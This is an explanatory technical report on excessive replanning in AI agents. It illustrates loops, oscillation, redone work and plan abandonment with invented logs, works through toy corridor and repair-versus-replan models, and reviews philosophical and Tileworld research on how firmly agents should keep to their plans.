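# Excessive replanning in AI agents: loops, switching between strategies and abandoned plans

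## What replanning is and how it can go wrong

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result as text, and chooses the next action. The model itself only writes text. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies its prompts, tools and memory, carries out the actions and decides when to call the model again. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) lets the model draft a plan but requires the surrounding architecture to adopt, monitor and revise it by explicit rules. An agent's designers therefore largely decide how often it replans.

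Suppose a web shop charges the wrong total when a customer enters a discount code, and the owner asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent might plan to write a test that reproduces the wrong total, find the function that computes discounts, correct it, run all the shop's tests and describe the change to the owner. This report uses "plan" as *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does, to mean a sequence of actions that the model generates from the goal and the environment. Along the way the agent pursues subgoals, which are intermediate results that matter because they serve the overall goal, such as the test that reproduces the wrong total.

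Halfway through, the agent discovers that the discount function belongs to an outside library that it cannot edit. It can repair the plan by changing the broken part (correcting the library's result in the shop's own code) and keeping the rest. Or it can replan, producing a new plan from the goal and the current situation. When replanning, the agent may keep the old subgoals and look only for new steps towards them, or it may go further and re-derive the subgoals from the overall goal. Plan distance measures how much a revision changes the plan. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans, so replacing one step with another gives a distance of two. The distance is usually small for a repair and large for replanning.

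### Four schedules

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, write the decision to replan as a variable *d* that is either 1 or 0 at each step *t*:

*p*ₜ = *d*ₜ · (new plan) + (1 − *d*ₜ) · *p*ₜ₋₁

The model writes a new plan when *d* is 1 and keeps the old one when *d* is 0. Either way, it then picks an action based on the current plan and everything in its context, the text it receives as input. A schedule is a rule for setting *d*, and four are in common use or under study.

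Under the simplest rule, the agent plans before every action, so *d* is always 1. Under a second rule, it plans every *k* actions, where *k* is the replanning interval. With an interval of four, the agent fixing the checkout would write a plan before actions 1, 5 and 9, whatever happened in between. It might keep following a plan that broke at action 2 until it replanned before action 5, or it might replace a sound plan in the middle of an edit.

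In triggered replanning, the agent plans once and replans only when a specified event occurs, such as a failed action or a surprising observation. The agents in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) work this way. When a step fails, the model receives the history, including the failed attempt, and plans the rest of the problem instead of starting again from the first action. How well this works depends largely on the trigger. Software can easily detect a command that returns an error, but it has more trouble detecting an assumption that has become false with no obvious sign. A trigger can also be too sensitive. Tewari notes that some scaffolds replan after every disturbance, which with unreliable tools means replanning almost constantly.

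The remaining option is to let the model decide when to plan. In Paglieri and colleagues' set-up, the model either starts its reply with a plan or goes straight to an action. Prompting alone did not work well. Models told to plan only when necessary often ended up always planning or never planning, so the team had to train them to decide when to plan.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known form of planning before every action, a cycle of thought, action and observation. A thought is text that changes nothing in the outside world but is added to the context, where it can guide what the model writes next. Yao and colleagues put a thought before every action for question answering and fact checking, but for household tasks in a text game and for online shopping, they let the model insert thoughts sparsely, at points it chose. Paglieri and colleagues' name for this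 approach, an "always-plan" strategy, therefore slightly overstates how often the model plans.

An agent that thinks before every action doesn't necessarily make a new plan each time. A thought such as "The total is off by 90 pence, so I should look at the rounding" selects the next action within the current plan, while "The tests are no help, so I will rewrite the checkout page" abandons that plan. ReAct allows both kinds of thought. A ReAct agent may have no plan apart from sentences scattered through its earlier thoughts, so its log doesn't mark where one plan ended and another began. In ReWOO, a design that Nowaczyk discusses alongside ReAct, the model drafts the whole plan first, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet, so that a supervisor can inspect the plan before anything runs. Experimental results from agents that write out a full plan at every step apply to a ReAct agent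 only to the extent that its thoughts rewrite the plan.

### Why designers re-derive subgoals at all

A plan that an agent writes at the start depends on guesses about files it has not opened and pages it has not visited. The plan also becomes less useful as the agent acts and the situation changes, which Paglieri and colleagues call plan drift. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) offers some evidence that revision helps. Its agents completed substantially more of their subgoals after exploring a website and replanning once, although their new plans matched human ones less closely. For plans in ordinary language, the matched share fell from 79.6% to 65.0%. Part of the gain must come from what the agents learned by exploring, and a benefit from one well-timed revision does not show that constant revision helps. Still, an agent has to replan at some point to include what it has learned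 in its plan.

A more specific reason to re-derive subgoals is that a subgoal can stop serving its purpose. The agent in the shop adopted "make the discount test pass" because a passing test would mean a correct price. If the owner changed the discount rules last month, the test still checks for the old price. The subgoal looks good because it is concrete, easy to check and almost reached, but reaching it would now mean charging customers the wrong amount. Plan repair will not catch this, because it keeps whatever is not visibly broken, and ordinary replanning may only find a better way to make the same test pass. To drop the subgoal, the agent has to go back to the owner's request and work out what would satisfy it now.

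Huang and colleagues describe a related trade-off in how agents break tasks down. An agent that sets all its subtasks at the start keeps them closely tied to the original task, but one error can make the whole attempt fail unless the subtasks are adjusted. Planning one or two subtasks at a time lets the agent respond to feedback, but over a long run it may drift from the original goal. Going back to the goal is a remedy for both problems, but it also reopens every decision the agent has made.

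For that reason, an older tradition in agent design that describes agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions treats an adopted plan as a commitment. The agent keeps to the plan while its conditions hold, and reconsiders when a stated trigger occurs. Nowaczyk writes that this kind of commitment makes behaviour predictable and reduces thrashing, in which an agent revises its plans so often that it uses up effort without making progress.

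### Four failures, as they look in a log

A loop is a repeated sequence of actions that brings no new information or progress. The following log, like all those below, is invented.

```
INVENTED LOG: loop
21  run_test("discount")      -> FAILED: expected 17.10, got 18.00
22  open_file("discount.py")  -> 140 lines
23  run_test("discount")      -> FAILED: expected 17.10, got 18.00
24  open_file("discount.py")  -> 140 lines
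25  run_test("discount")      -> FAILED: expected 17.10, got 18.00
26  open_file("discount.py")  -> 140 lines
```

Whether a detector catches this depends on its rule. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the report of a joint testing exercise by government AI institutes, counts an agent as repetitive when it makes the same tool call with identical arguments on three or more consecutive turns. This rule would miss the invented agent, which alternates between two calls. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares two neighbouring, equally long stretches of the log and checks whether the later one repeats the earlier in substance with no observable progress. With stretches of two steps, that rule finds the loop. It takes more computation, since a language model has to judge each pair of stretches, but the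 condition about progress is useful because repeated actions can still achieve something. For example, the first report illustrates repetition with an agent typing "HEAD NORTH" three times, which could simply be walking in a game with a map.

Oscillation is switching back and forth between alternatives when nothing relevant has changed.

```
INVENTED LOG: oscillation
31  PLAN: correct the rounding in discount.py
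32  edit_file("discount.py")  -> saved
33  PLAN: leave discount.py alone, round the total in checkout.py
34  undo_edit("discount.py")  -> restored
35  edit_file("checkout.py")  -> saved
36  PLAN: correct the rounding in discount.py
37  undo_edit("checkout.py")  -> restored
```

An agent has this problem when it returns to an earlier choice without having learned anything that justifies the return. Here the agent tested neither version, so it had learned nothing new. Going back would have been sensible if a test at step 36 had shown that the change to the checkout page broke something else. Seah and colleagues had a language model scan their logs for an inability to decide between strategies, which they labelled separately from repetitive actions and from fixation on one approach.

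Redone work means that the agent achieves again a subgoal it had already achieved, although the earlier result was still good.

```
INVENTED LOG: redone work
12  write_file("test_discount.py")  -> saved
13  run_test("discount")            -> FAILED as intended, bug reproduced
14  PLAN: 1. reproduce the bug  2. find the fault  3. correct it
15  write_file("test_bug.py")       -> saved
16  run_test("bug")                 -> FAILED as intended, bug reproduced
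```

The new plan at step 14 starts from the goal and leaves out the work already done. Replanning could explain this, but so could a lost record. If the scaffold had deleted steps 12 and 13 from the context to save space, any agent would have started over, whatever its replanning schedule. Anyone reading the log should therefore check whether the record of the finished work was still in the model's input when it made the new plan.

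In the remaining failure, the agent abandons a valid plan. The plan's next step was still possible and still served the goal, and the agent had neither evidence against the plan nor a replacement good enough to justify the change.

```
INVENTED LOG: abandonment of a valid plan
30  run_test("all")             -> 9 failed
39  edit_file("discount.py")    -> saved
40  run_test("all")             -> 1 failed
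41  PLAN: write a new discount module from scratch
42  delete_file("discount.py")  -> deleted
```

This is the hardest of the four to establish, because the new plan may be better. A log can show that the old plan was making progress (failing tests had dropped from nine to one) and that no error or discovery came before the switch, but not how the old plan would have ended. Some designers guard against needless switches with a switching margin, also called hysteresis, where the agent drops its current plan only if a new one looks better by more than a set amount. Tewari uses "abandon" to mean giving up the goal itself, for example by handing the task to a person, whereas the agent in the log has kept its goal.

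### Loops with opposite causes

We can't infer from a loop in one of these logs that the agent replans too much. Suppose that, for the loop from steps 21 to 26, the scaffold had also recorded the agent's plans, and that the agent rewrote them after every two actions.

```
INVENTED LOG: a loop with constant replanning
    PLAN: 1. run the test  2. read discount.py  3. correct the rounding
21  run_test("discount")      -> FAILED: expected 17.10, got 18.00
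22  open_file("discount.py")  -> 140 lines
    PLAN: 1. run the test  2. read discount.py  3. check how tax is added
23  run_test("discount")      -> FAILED: expected 17.10, got 18.00
24  open_file("discount.py")  -> 140 lines
    PLAN: 1. run the test  2. read discount.py  3. inspect the price table
```

An agent that keeps running the same test and rereading the same file may be replanning too often or failing to replan. In the first case, called thrashing, every new plan starts with those two steps, and the agent revises the plan before reaching the third. A longer interval between revisions would let it reach the step that matters. In the second case, called perseveration, the agent has one plan, to run the test and reread the file until the test passes, and it repeats this failed approach because it never revises the plan. A longer interval would not help and could make things worse.

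Several studies have found perseveration in AI agents. In cybersecurity tests by Seah and colleagues, one of the two models kept reusing a plan after it had failed. Their check for stagnant reasoning, which looks for consecutive passages with more than 75% textual similarity, flagged over half of that model's runs. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models repeat calls they have just seen fail, character for character in 31% of failed actions under the standard set-up. Perseveration can occur even when an agent has many chances to replan. ReAct agents can revise their plan before every action, but Yao and colleagues found that they frequently repeated their previous thoughts and actions. A useful log therefore records how often the scaffold prompts for a plan separately from how much the plan changes.

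Bi and colleagues describe a case that is harder to classify. One program, an orchestrator, gave instructions to another that browsed the web. The browsing program kept clicking on the same page and getting the same view, even after the orchestrator refined its instructions. It is therefore doubtful that planning more or less often would have helped.

To show that excessive replanning causes a failure, a comparison has to make the failure rarer by changing only the replanning schedule, while the model, tasks, tools and memory stay the same. Each schedule needs many runs because a model can behave differently on two attempts at the same task. If loops become rarer as the agent replans less often, it was replanning too much, and if they become more common, it was replanning too little. If their frequency hardly changes, the cause is probably something else, and the next things to vary are whether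 the plan stays in the context and which model the agent uses.

Paglieri and colleagues came close to this comparison when they varied the interval between plans for a single untrained model, and intermediate intervals did best. But it is hard to change only the schedule, because an agent that plans at every step also fills its context with plans. The researchers suggest that longer contexts may draw the model's attention away from what matters. A stricter test would hold the amount of text constant. It would also count loops and reversals directly, because a higher success rate could have another cause.

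## Why choosing again can make an agent worse, in theory

Replanning before every action would do no harm to an agent that thought instantly, always chose well and worked alone, but real agents fall short of this. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an agent with limited time to think does better if it normally treats its plans as settled.

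Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) illustrates the argument with his own flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he has settled on the flight, he has a definite problem to solve: how to get to the airport. He can ignore the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to see a friend then, so he only has to compare a cab with a bus. His spouse can also plan to meet him when he arrives. If he kept reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday, he would have to keep reopening the smaller decisions too, and his spouse could not rely on any of them.

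An agent can be right to carry out a plan that it would have dropped if it had reconsidered. Suppose someone chooses the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. Thinking it over might show that the concert is now slightly better. But thinking takes time, and changing one plan can disrupt others built around it. For Bratman, reconsidering is worthwhile only when the gain from switching outweighs the lost time and the disruption.

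An agent can't calculate that gain each time without doing the thinking it wanted to avoid. Bratman argues that people instead rely on habits of reopening a plan in some circumstances and carrying on in others. He considers such a habit reasonable if its long-run effects are good enough.

### The objection from bad plans

A good habit can still give a bad result in a particular case. Bratman compares this difficulty with an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that have the best consequences overall. Smart argued that keeping a rule is superstitious "rule-worship" if someone can see that breaking it would be better this time. An agent seems to make the same mistake if it can see that its plan is bad but keeps it only because keeping plans usually works well.

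Bratman replies that the habits apply only when new information merely raises a doubt, as the ticket price does. If the agent believes that its plan is impossible, or that switching is obviously worthwhile, it has to reconsider unless it has a special reason to distrust its own judgement. This deals with plainly bad plans, but an agent can still keep a plan that has gone wrong with no obvious sign. The exception for distrust also matters more for language-model agents than for most people. If a model prefers a new plan in one call and the old plan in the next, given the same information, its designer has a reason to discount both judgements.

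Bratman also conjectures that people who build machines face an easier question, because they can install whichever policy works best in the long run, even if it occasionally makes the machine keep a clearly worse plan.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the argument into a design in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. Their agent's current plans act as a filter, so it normally ignores any option that conflicts with them. A filter override lists the conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway. The agent then weighs that option against its plan and may still keep the plan.

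Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with Rosie, an imaginary robot that sets out to mend a computer screen by replacing its picture tube. If Rosie discovers that the only fault is the contrast setting, rethinking the plan saves a tube. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, rethinking is a mistake, because it leads to a slightly better repair but takes more time than the improvement is worth. Failing to rethink can also be a mistake, as when Rosie ignores a spare tube slightly better than the one it brought, but only if comparing the two would have been quick. They conclude that no setting of the override avoids both kinds of error, because making it sensitive enough to catch more improvements also wastes more thought.

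*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) gives extreme examples of both errors, switching plans too readily and failing to change them when necessary. A household robot called Bobby drops each task as soon as somebody gives it another, so it finishes nothing. After two software updates, Bobby keeps to its schedule but can't rearrange it. It starts cleaning the house at noon, as ordered, and takes three hours, so it misses the shopping scheduled for two o'clock and its owner gets no dinner.

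### Checking a plan and changing it

"Replanning" can mean either checking a plan or changing it, and an agent can reconsider a decision and still reach the same answer. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* separates the question of when an agent should reconsider a plan from how it should revise its plans if it changes its mind.

The check that decides whether to reopen a plan has to take less effort than the full decision, or the agent might as well decide afresh every time. Because it takes less effort, the check can't perfectly predict the result of the full decision. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option looks good enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. The agent fixing the web shop might, for example, search the release notes of each library update for the word "discount" and reopen its plan only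 if it finds a match.

Cariani acknowledges that a separate check may be redundant if deciding again takes very little effort. A language model can write a plan in seconds, but replanning can do harm even when it takes no time or effort, as a small example shows.

### Two exits

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, six steps from an exit at each end. It can use either exit, and both look equally good, so it picks a direction at random each time it plans. It then walks *k* steps before planning again.

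An agent with an interval of six picks a direction once and arrives after six steps. An agent with an interval of one picks a direction at every step and wanders back and forth. Nothing in the corridor has changed, so its reversals are pure oscillation. To find how long it takes, we can use a standard result about random walks: a walker that moves one unit left or right at random needs *N*² moves on average to get *N* units from its starting point. Our agent moves in units of *k* steps, so it has 6/*k* units to cover and makes (6/*k*)² plans on average. Each plan lasts *k* steps, so the average journey is

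*k* · (6/*k*)² = 36/*k* steps.

This gives 36 steps for an interval of one, 18 for two, 12 for three and 6 for six. (The formula applies only to intervals that divide six evenly.)

Now suppose that, with probability *q*, one exit closes just after the agent sets off, and that each exit is equally likely to be the one that closes. The agent discovers this only when it next plans or when it arrives at the closed exit, and it then walks straight to the open one. By that time it has taken *k* steps. It is equally likely to have walked towards the open exit, leaving 6 − *k* steps, or away from it, leaving 6 + *k*. The remaining distance therefore averages six steps, and the whole journey averages 6 + *k*. Combining journeys with and without a closure gives

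average steps = (1 − *q*) · 36/*k* + *q* · (6 + *k*).

| Agent | Average steps | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 0.9 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans every step | 36 − 29*q* | 36 | 21.5 | 12.8 | 9.9 | 7 |
| Plans every 2 steps | 18 − 10*q* | 18 | 13 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Plans every 3 steps | 12 − 3*q* | 12 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9 |
| Plans every 6 steps | 6 + 6*q* | 6 | 9 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 12 |
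| Checks every step, turns only for a closure | 6 + *q* | 6 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 7 |

The best interval shortens as closures become more likely. Of the four intervals, six steps is best until *q* reaches 2/3, three steps from 2/3 to 6/7, and two steps from 6/7 to 18/19. Planning at every step is best only above 18/19, when a closure is almost certain.

The agent in the last row looks at the exits after every step but changes direction only if it sees that the exit ahead has closed. It takes six steps when nothing changes. When an exit closes, it notices after one step and takes seven steps on average, so its overall average is 6 + *q*. No fixed interval does better at any value of *q*, because this agent never reverses without a reason and reacts as quickly as one that replans constantly.

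### What the example leaves out

The most important assumption is that the planner ignores which exit is nearer. A planner that considered distance would pick at random only once. After the first step, one exit would be five steps away and the other seven, so every later plan would repeat the first unless the nearer exit had closed. This agent could replan at every step without harm, still averaging 6 + *q* steps.

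Many planners probably lie between these extremes. Suppose an agent replans at every step and picks the nearer exit with a fixed probability, except in the middle, where it picks at random. With no closures, it takes an average of 36 steps to get out if that probability is 50%, about 10.5 at 75% and about 7.2 at 90%. Cutting the planner's error rate from 50% to 25% removes 85% of the wasted steps, so a replanning interval that suits a weak model may be needlessly long for a slightly better one.

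The example also assumes that checks are accurate and take no time. The checking agent checks five times on an undisturbed journey and once when an exit closes. If each check takes as long as *c* steps, its average is therefore 6 + *q* + *c*(5 − 4*q*) steps. When an exit closes on one journey in ten, a check must take less than about 0.11 of a step for this agent to be faster on average than one that plans once.

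Errors can be as damaging as delays. Suppose no exit ever closes, but each check wrongly reports a closure ahead with probability *f*. If the agent turns round at each alarm and forgets the earlier ones, its journey averages (6 + 24*f*)/(1 − *f*) steps. One false alarm in ten checks raises the average from 6 steps to 9.3. At one false alarm in two checks, the average is back to 36 steps, and the agent is in effect choosing at random again.

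Checking also helps less when the closure becomes visible later. If the checking agent couldn't see a closure until it had taken five steps, it would average 11 steps on those journeys, only one fewer than the 12 taken by an agent that planned once.

### Weighing a new plan against its cost

The corridor adds a cost that Bratman's argument does not need. He worried about the effort of thinking and the upset to other plans, whereas the agent in the corridor loses time because its planner is inconsistent. Paglieri and colleagues propose a framework with room for the effort and the inconsistency. They define the planning advantage as the expected improvement from replacing the current plan with a new one:

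*A* = E[*V*(context, new plan) − *V*(context, old plan)]

Here *V* is the reward the agent can expect from now on with a given plan in place. E is the average over the plans the model might write, since it may write a different one each time.

In the corridor, with reward measured in steps saved, the planning advantage is usually negative. Suppose the agent has taken five steps towards an open exit and will follow its next plan to the end. The old plan needs one more step. A new plan is equally likely to need one step or eleven, so it needs six on average, and replanning loses five steps. Now suppose instead that the exit ahead closed at the start and the agent replans after its first step. The old plan would have taken it five more steps to the closed exit and then twelve back to the other exit. The new plan needs seven, so replanning saves ten steps. Paglieri and colleagues expect replanning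 to become more valuable as a plan ages and after surprising observations.

In their framework, an agent should replan only when the planning advantage exceeds the cost of planning:

*C* = *C*(tokens) + *C*(latency) + *C*(noise)

The token cost is proportional to the length of the plan. Latency is the time the agent spends planning, which costs almost nothing in their test environments because the world waits for the agent's turn. The noise term stands for the instability that frequent replanning can cause:

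*C*(noise) = *k* · *f* · (1 − *Q*)

In this formula, *f* is how often the agent plans and *Q* is the average quality of its plans. The constant *k* sets how heavily instability counts and is unrelated to the interval *k* in the corridor. The cost is highest when an agent often makes bad plans.

Paglieri and colleagues propose this term but do not measure it. They call it conceptual and do not calculate it during training. Instead, they penalize the agent only for the tokens in its plans and expect erratic planning to lower its reward anyway. The closest they come to measuring it is counting how often agents backtrack in one of their test environments. Their experiments with different planning intervals can show whether frequent planning lowers scores, but not whether the loss follows this formula.

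The exact form of the instability cost is doubtful. A bad new plan already reduces the planning advantage, so adding this cost may count the same loss twice. The formula also implies that halving the shortfall in plan quality halves the cost, but in the corridor, halving the planner's error rate cut the cost by much more than half. The term is safer to read as a reminder that replanning frequency and plan quality interact than as a way to calculate a replanning interval.

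### How damage spreads through a plan

Tewari builds a more detailed model in the paper that defines plan distance as a count of changed actions. The paper is dated November 2026 and is entirely theoretical. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI, and discloses that he may hold investments whose value the subject could affect.

The model begins when something makes part of a plan impossible, which can also affect later actions that rely on its results. The web-shop agent's plan had five steps. If each step relies on the one before, a failure puts that step and every later one in doubt, from all five steps if the first fails to only one if the last does. If every step is equally likely to fail, a failure affects three steps on average, compared with one if the steps are independent.

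Tewari's general formula for the average number of actions that one failure puts in doubt is

1 + *R*/*n*

where *n* is the number of actions left and *R* is the number of pairs in which one action relies, directly or indirectly, on the other. A chain of 30 actions gives 15.5. If the agent can arrange the same 30 actions as ten separate chains of three, the average falls to two. These figures assume the worst, since the agent may find a substitute for the broken action that leaves the later ones intact.

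The share of the remaining plan in doubt is the depth of the damage, *d*, which runs from 0 to 1. The agent then compares the value of its three options:

- Repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*ᵣ(*d*) − σ · (actions changed by repair)
- Replan: *V* − *c*ₚ − σ · (actions changed by replanning)
- Give up: *W*

*V* is the value of completing the best plan still available, and *W* is the value of giving up the goal. Repair has a computing cost, *c*ᵣ, and loses some quality, Δ, because the agent searches only near its old plan. Both grow with the damage. Replanning has a fixed computing cost, *c*ₚ, but usually changes many more actions. The designer sets a penalty, σ, for each changed action to represent the disruption to everybody who relied on the old plan, such as a supervisor who approved it or another agent working alongside it. Tewari derives this penalty partly from Bratman's point about coordination.

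### When to repair and when to replan

The value of repairing a plan falls as the damage to it increases, while the value of replanning stays the same. If a new plan is worth more than giving up, the agent should therefore repair when the damage is below a threshold, *d**, and replan when it is above.

Tewari's baseline has 30 actions left, a completed plan worth 40 and a replanning cost of 3. Repair costs 6*d*^1.2 to compute, loses 8*d*^1.5 in quality and changes 7.5*d* actions, while replanning changes 24. Setting the value of repair equal to the value of replanning gives

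6*d*^1.2 + 8*d*^1.5 = 3 + σ(24 − 7.5*d*).

With no penalty for changes, the right-hand side is 3 and the solution is *d** ≈ 0.32, which makes the left-hand terms about 1.54 and 1.46. With a penalty of 0.25 per changed action, the solution is *d** ≈ 0.65. The left-hand terms are then 3.58 and 4.20, which add up to 7.78, the same as the right-hand side. The agent tolerates about twice as much damage before it replans because a new plan carries a penalty of 6 for the actions it changes, twice the penalty for computing it.

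If giving up is worth 30, it is better than replanning once the price passes 0.29. At a price of 0.3, the agent should repair damage up to a depth of about 0.69 and give up if the damage is deeper.

Tewari chose these numbers to illustrate how the model behaves and fitted nothing to data, so a designer shouldn't expect the same numbers from a real agent. A separate program confirmed the mathematics with 1.6 million evaluations, but this didn't test whether real agents resemble the model. Tewari also compares the model with published results, including a benchmark of disrupted travel plans, and finds that they match only in their general pattern.

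### Why cheaper planning leads to more changes

When making a new plan takes less effort, the value of replanning rises while the value of repair stays the same. This lowers the threshold for replanning, so the agent starts again after damage it would once have repaired. We can see the effect in a chain of 30 actions by counting how many of the 30 possible single failures would make the agent replan.

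| Replanning cost | Price per changed action | Threshold *d** | Failures that lead to replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.32 | 21 of 30 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 11 of 30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 16 of 30 |

When neither planning nor changing the plan carries a penalty, the agent discards its plan after any failure. Its choice also depends on how the plan is structured. If the plan consists of ten chains of three actions, one failure puts at most three of the 30 actions in doubt, a depth of 0.1, so the agent would repair the plan after any single failure in three of the four rows.

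Tewari concludes that once making a new plan takes no effort, an agent should stick to its old one only for the sake of the people or other agents who rely on it. If planning keeps getting easier, a scaffold would then have to measure how much each new plan changes and penalize the agent accordingly. The exception is when an agent can patch small damage to its plan with no effort or loss of quality, because it then has no reason to start again.

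The conclusion also depends on the main model's assumption that replanning always finds the best available plan, which rules out what happened in the corridor. An appendix lets replanning fail, which in effect increases the penalty for replanning. Suppose giving up is worth 20, repairs always succeed, and replanning fails one time in ten. If neither replanning nor changing the plan carries a penalty, the baseline threshold rises from 0 to about 0.24. An agent with an unreliable planner therefore has a reason to keep a damaged plan even when nobody else depends on that plan.

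### Carrying on, and measuring the damage first

Tewari also considers repeated disturbances that leave a plan workable but make it gradually worse to follow. If revising carried no penalty, the agent would lose nothing by revising at once. If every revision carries at least some fixed penalty, the agent does better to keep its plan while the mismatch is small. Tewari calls this range of small mismatches the inaction band. Within it, the agent follows a worse plan than it would choose if revising carried no penalty. The band gives a theoretical reason for a switching margin, which designers otherwise set by hand.

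In this version, an agent can't keep repairing a plan forever if each repair adds enough to the burden of running it. Tewari calls the accumulated burden patch debt. When it outweighs the savings from repairing, the agent should rebuild the whole plan. This version assumes that patches always add to the burden, but Tewari notes that a repair that tidies the plan could reduce it.

In 22 of 25 randomly chosen versions of Tewari's model, the inaction band became wider as disturbances became more frequent. In the corridor, however, the best interval was shorter when closures were more frequent. This is probably because an exit closes at most once, so an agent that turns round has solved the problem, while in Tewari's model the next disturbance may soon undo a repair.

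An agent often knows that something has gone wrong but not how deep the damage is, and it can spend effort measuring the depth before it changes anything. Suppose, with the baseline values and no penalty for changes, that the depth is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. Without measuring, replanning is worth 37 and repairing is worth about 36.2 on average. An agent that measured first would repair the shallow damage, worth 39.4, and replan after the deep damage, worth 37. Its average would be 38.2 before subtracting the effort of measuring, so measuring is worthwhile if that effort lowers the value by less than about 1.2. If the possible depths were 0.5 and 0.9 instead, the agent would replan in both cases, so measuring would be a waste. In Tewari's model, it is therefore best to replan after every disruption, without diagnosis, when the damage is predictably deep and a fresh plan is better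 than giving up.

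## Simulations with planners that are not language models

Around 1990, researchers began using simulations to measure how firmly an agent should keep to its plans. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot that earns points by carrying tiles to holes on a grid while objects appear and disappear around it. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best rule for when to think and when to act to depend on the environment, so they made the agent and its world separately adjustable. A researcher can therefore change how often the agent reconsiders its plan while keeping the planner and task the same, which is much harder with a language-model agent.

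### Bold and cautious agents

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares agents with different levels of commitment in a simplified Tileworld, where agents travel to holes that can vanish. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before it reconsiders, so it can waste a journey on a hole that has vanished. A cautious agent avoids that mistake by reconsidering at every opportunity, but it spends more time thinking, and holes may vanish in the meantime.

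Their results favoured commitment. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the work with a harder task. Its agent used a filter, which Pollack had designed earlier with Bratman, to ignore options that conflicted with its plans. In the original Tileworld, a hole earned the same points however the agent filled it, so the agent had little to think about. Pollack added fuel to maintain, stockpiles to build and tiles of different shapes, with extra points for matching a tile to its hole.

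The experiment tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change and ran each combination 51 times (7,854 runs). The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan. More committed agents tended to score higher.

The benefit depended on the speed of the world. Pollack compared the two extreme agents with a *t*-test, which divides the difference between their average scores by the uncertainty in that difference. The *t* value rose from 1.1 in the slowest world to 7.0 at a rate of 20, then fell to 0.7 in the fastest world, at a rate of 60. The difference could plausibly be due to chance only in the slowest and fastest worlds.

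Pollack explains the rise and fall by two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them all, so ignoring some has little benefit. As the world speeds up, thinking takes time that the agent needs to act, and commitment becomes more valuable. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so missing a good opportunity does more harm. In the fastest world, both agents scored very poorly.

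Commitment never lowered the average score in the range that Pollack tested, although she describes the gain as "not enormous". The score levelled off at both high and low levels of commitment, so a designer would not have had to find an exact setting.

### Where the ranking reverses

*Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) found conditions in which the cautious agent did better. It used a simpler Tileworld, a grid of 20 by 20 squares in which the agent only has to reach a hole to score. The agent sees the whole grid and always takes the fastest route to the nearest hole. Schut and Wooldridge varied the planning time from zero to four time steps.

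In Schut and Wooldridge's simulations, when planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of change of about 28, meaning that the world took about 28 steps for each step the agent took.

| Rate of change | A hole lasts (agent's steps) | A new hole appears every (agent's steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 to 960 | 60 to 240 |
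| 10 | 24 to 96 | 6 to 24 |
| 28 | 9 to 34 | 2 to 9 |
| 80 | 3 to 12 | 1 to 3 |

The agent can move diagonally, so two squares picked at random are about nine steps apart on average. The ranking therefore reverses at roughly the speed where some holes last no longer than an average journey. When the world changes faster than that, a bold agent often walks to a hole that has already disappeared.

It is less obvious why the cautious agent did worse in slow worlds, since planning took it no time. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan when little is likely to change. The rule of always choosing the nearest hole may also have contributed. Suppose the agent is four steps from an old hole that will vanish in six, and a new hole appears three steps behind it. If the agent carries on, it reaches the old hole after four steps and the new one seven steps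 later. If it turns back, it reaches the new hole after three steps, but the old one vanishes before the agent can get there. Replanning at every step can therefore do harm even with a perfectly consistent planner, if the planner considers only the next goal.

The cautious agent performed worst when planning was slow. If a plan takes four time steps to make, a bold agent reaches a hole ten steps away in 14 time steps, while a cautious agent needs 50 because it plans before each step. Thinking also took time for Pollack's agents, which may be why the least committed one never overtook the most committed one, even in fast worlds.

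### Agents that choose when to reconsider

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. They based it on earlier work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats thinking as one of the actions an agent can choose. The agent estimates how much thinking would improve its next action and how much harm the delay would do, and thinks only if the improvement outweighs the harm.

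In Tileworld, they replaced this calculation with a simple comparison. The agent estimates the distance to a better target by dividing the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes that have probably appeared since it last reconsidered. It keeps walking if its current target is nearer than that. For example, if the average distance is nine steps and three holes have probably appeared, the estimate is three steps, so the agent carries on if its target is two steps away and reconsiders if it is five steps away.

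When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did better than the other two at every rate of change. When planning took longer, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge conclude that it still did better overall, which follows only if making fewer moves is better in itself.

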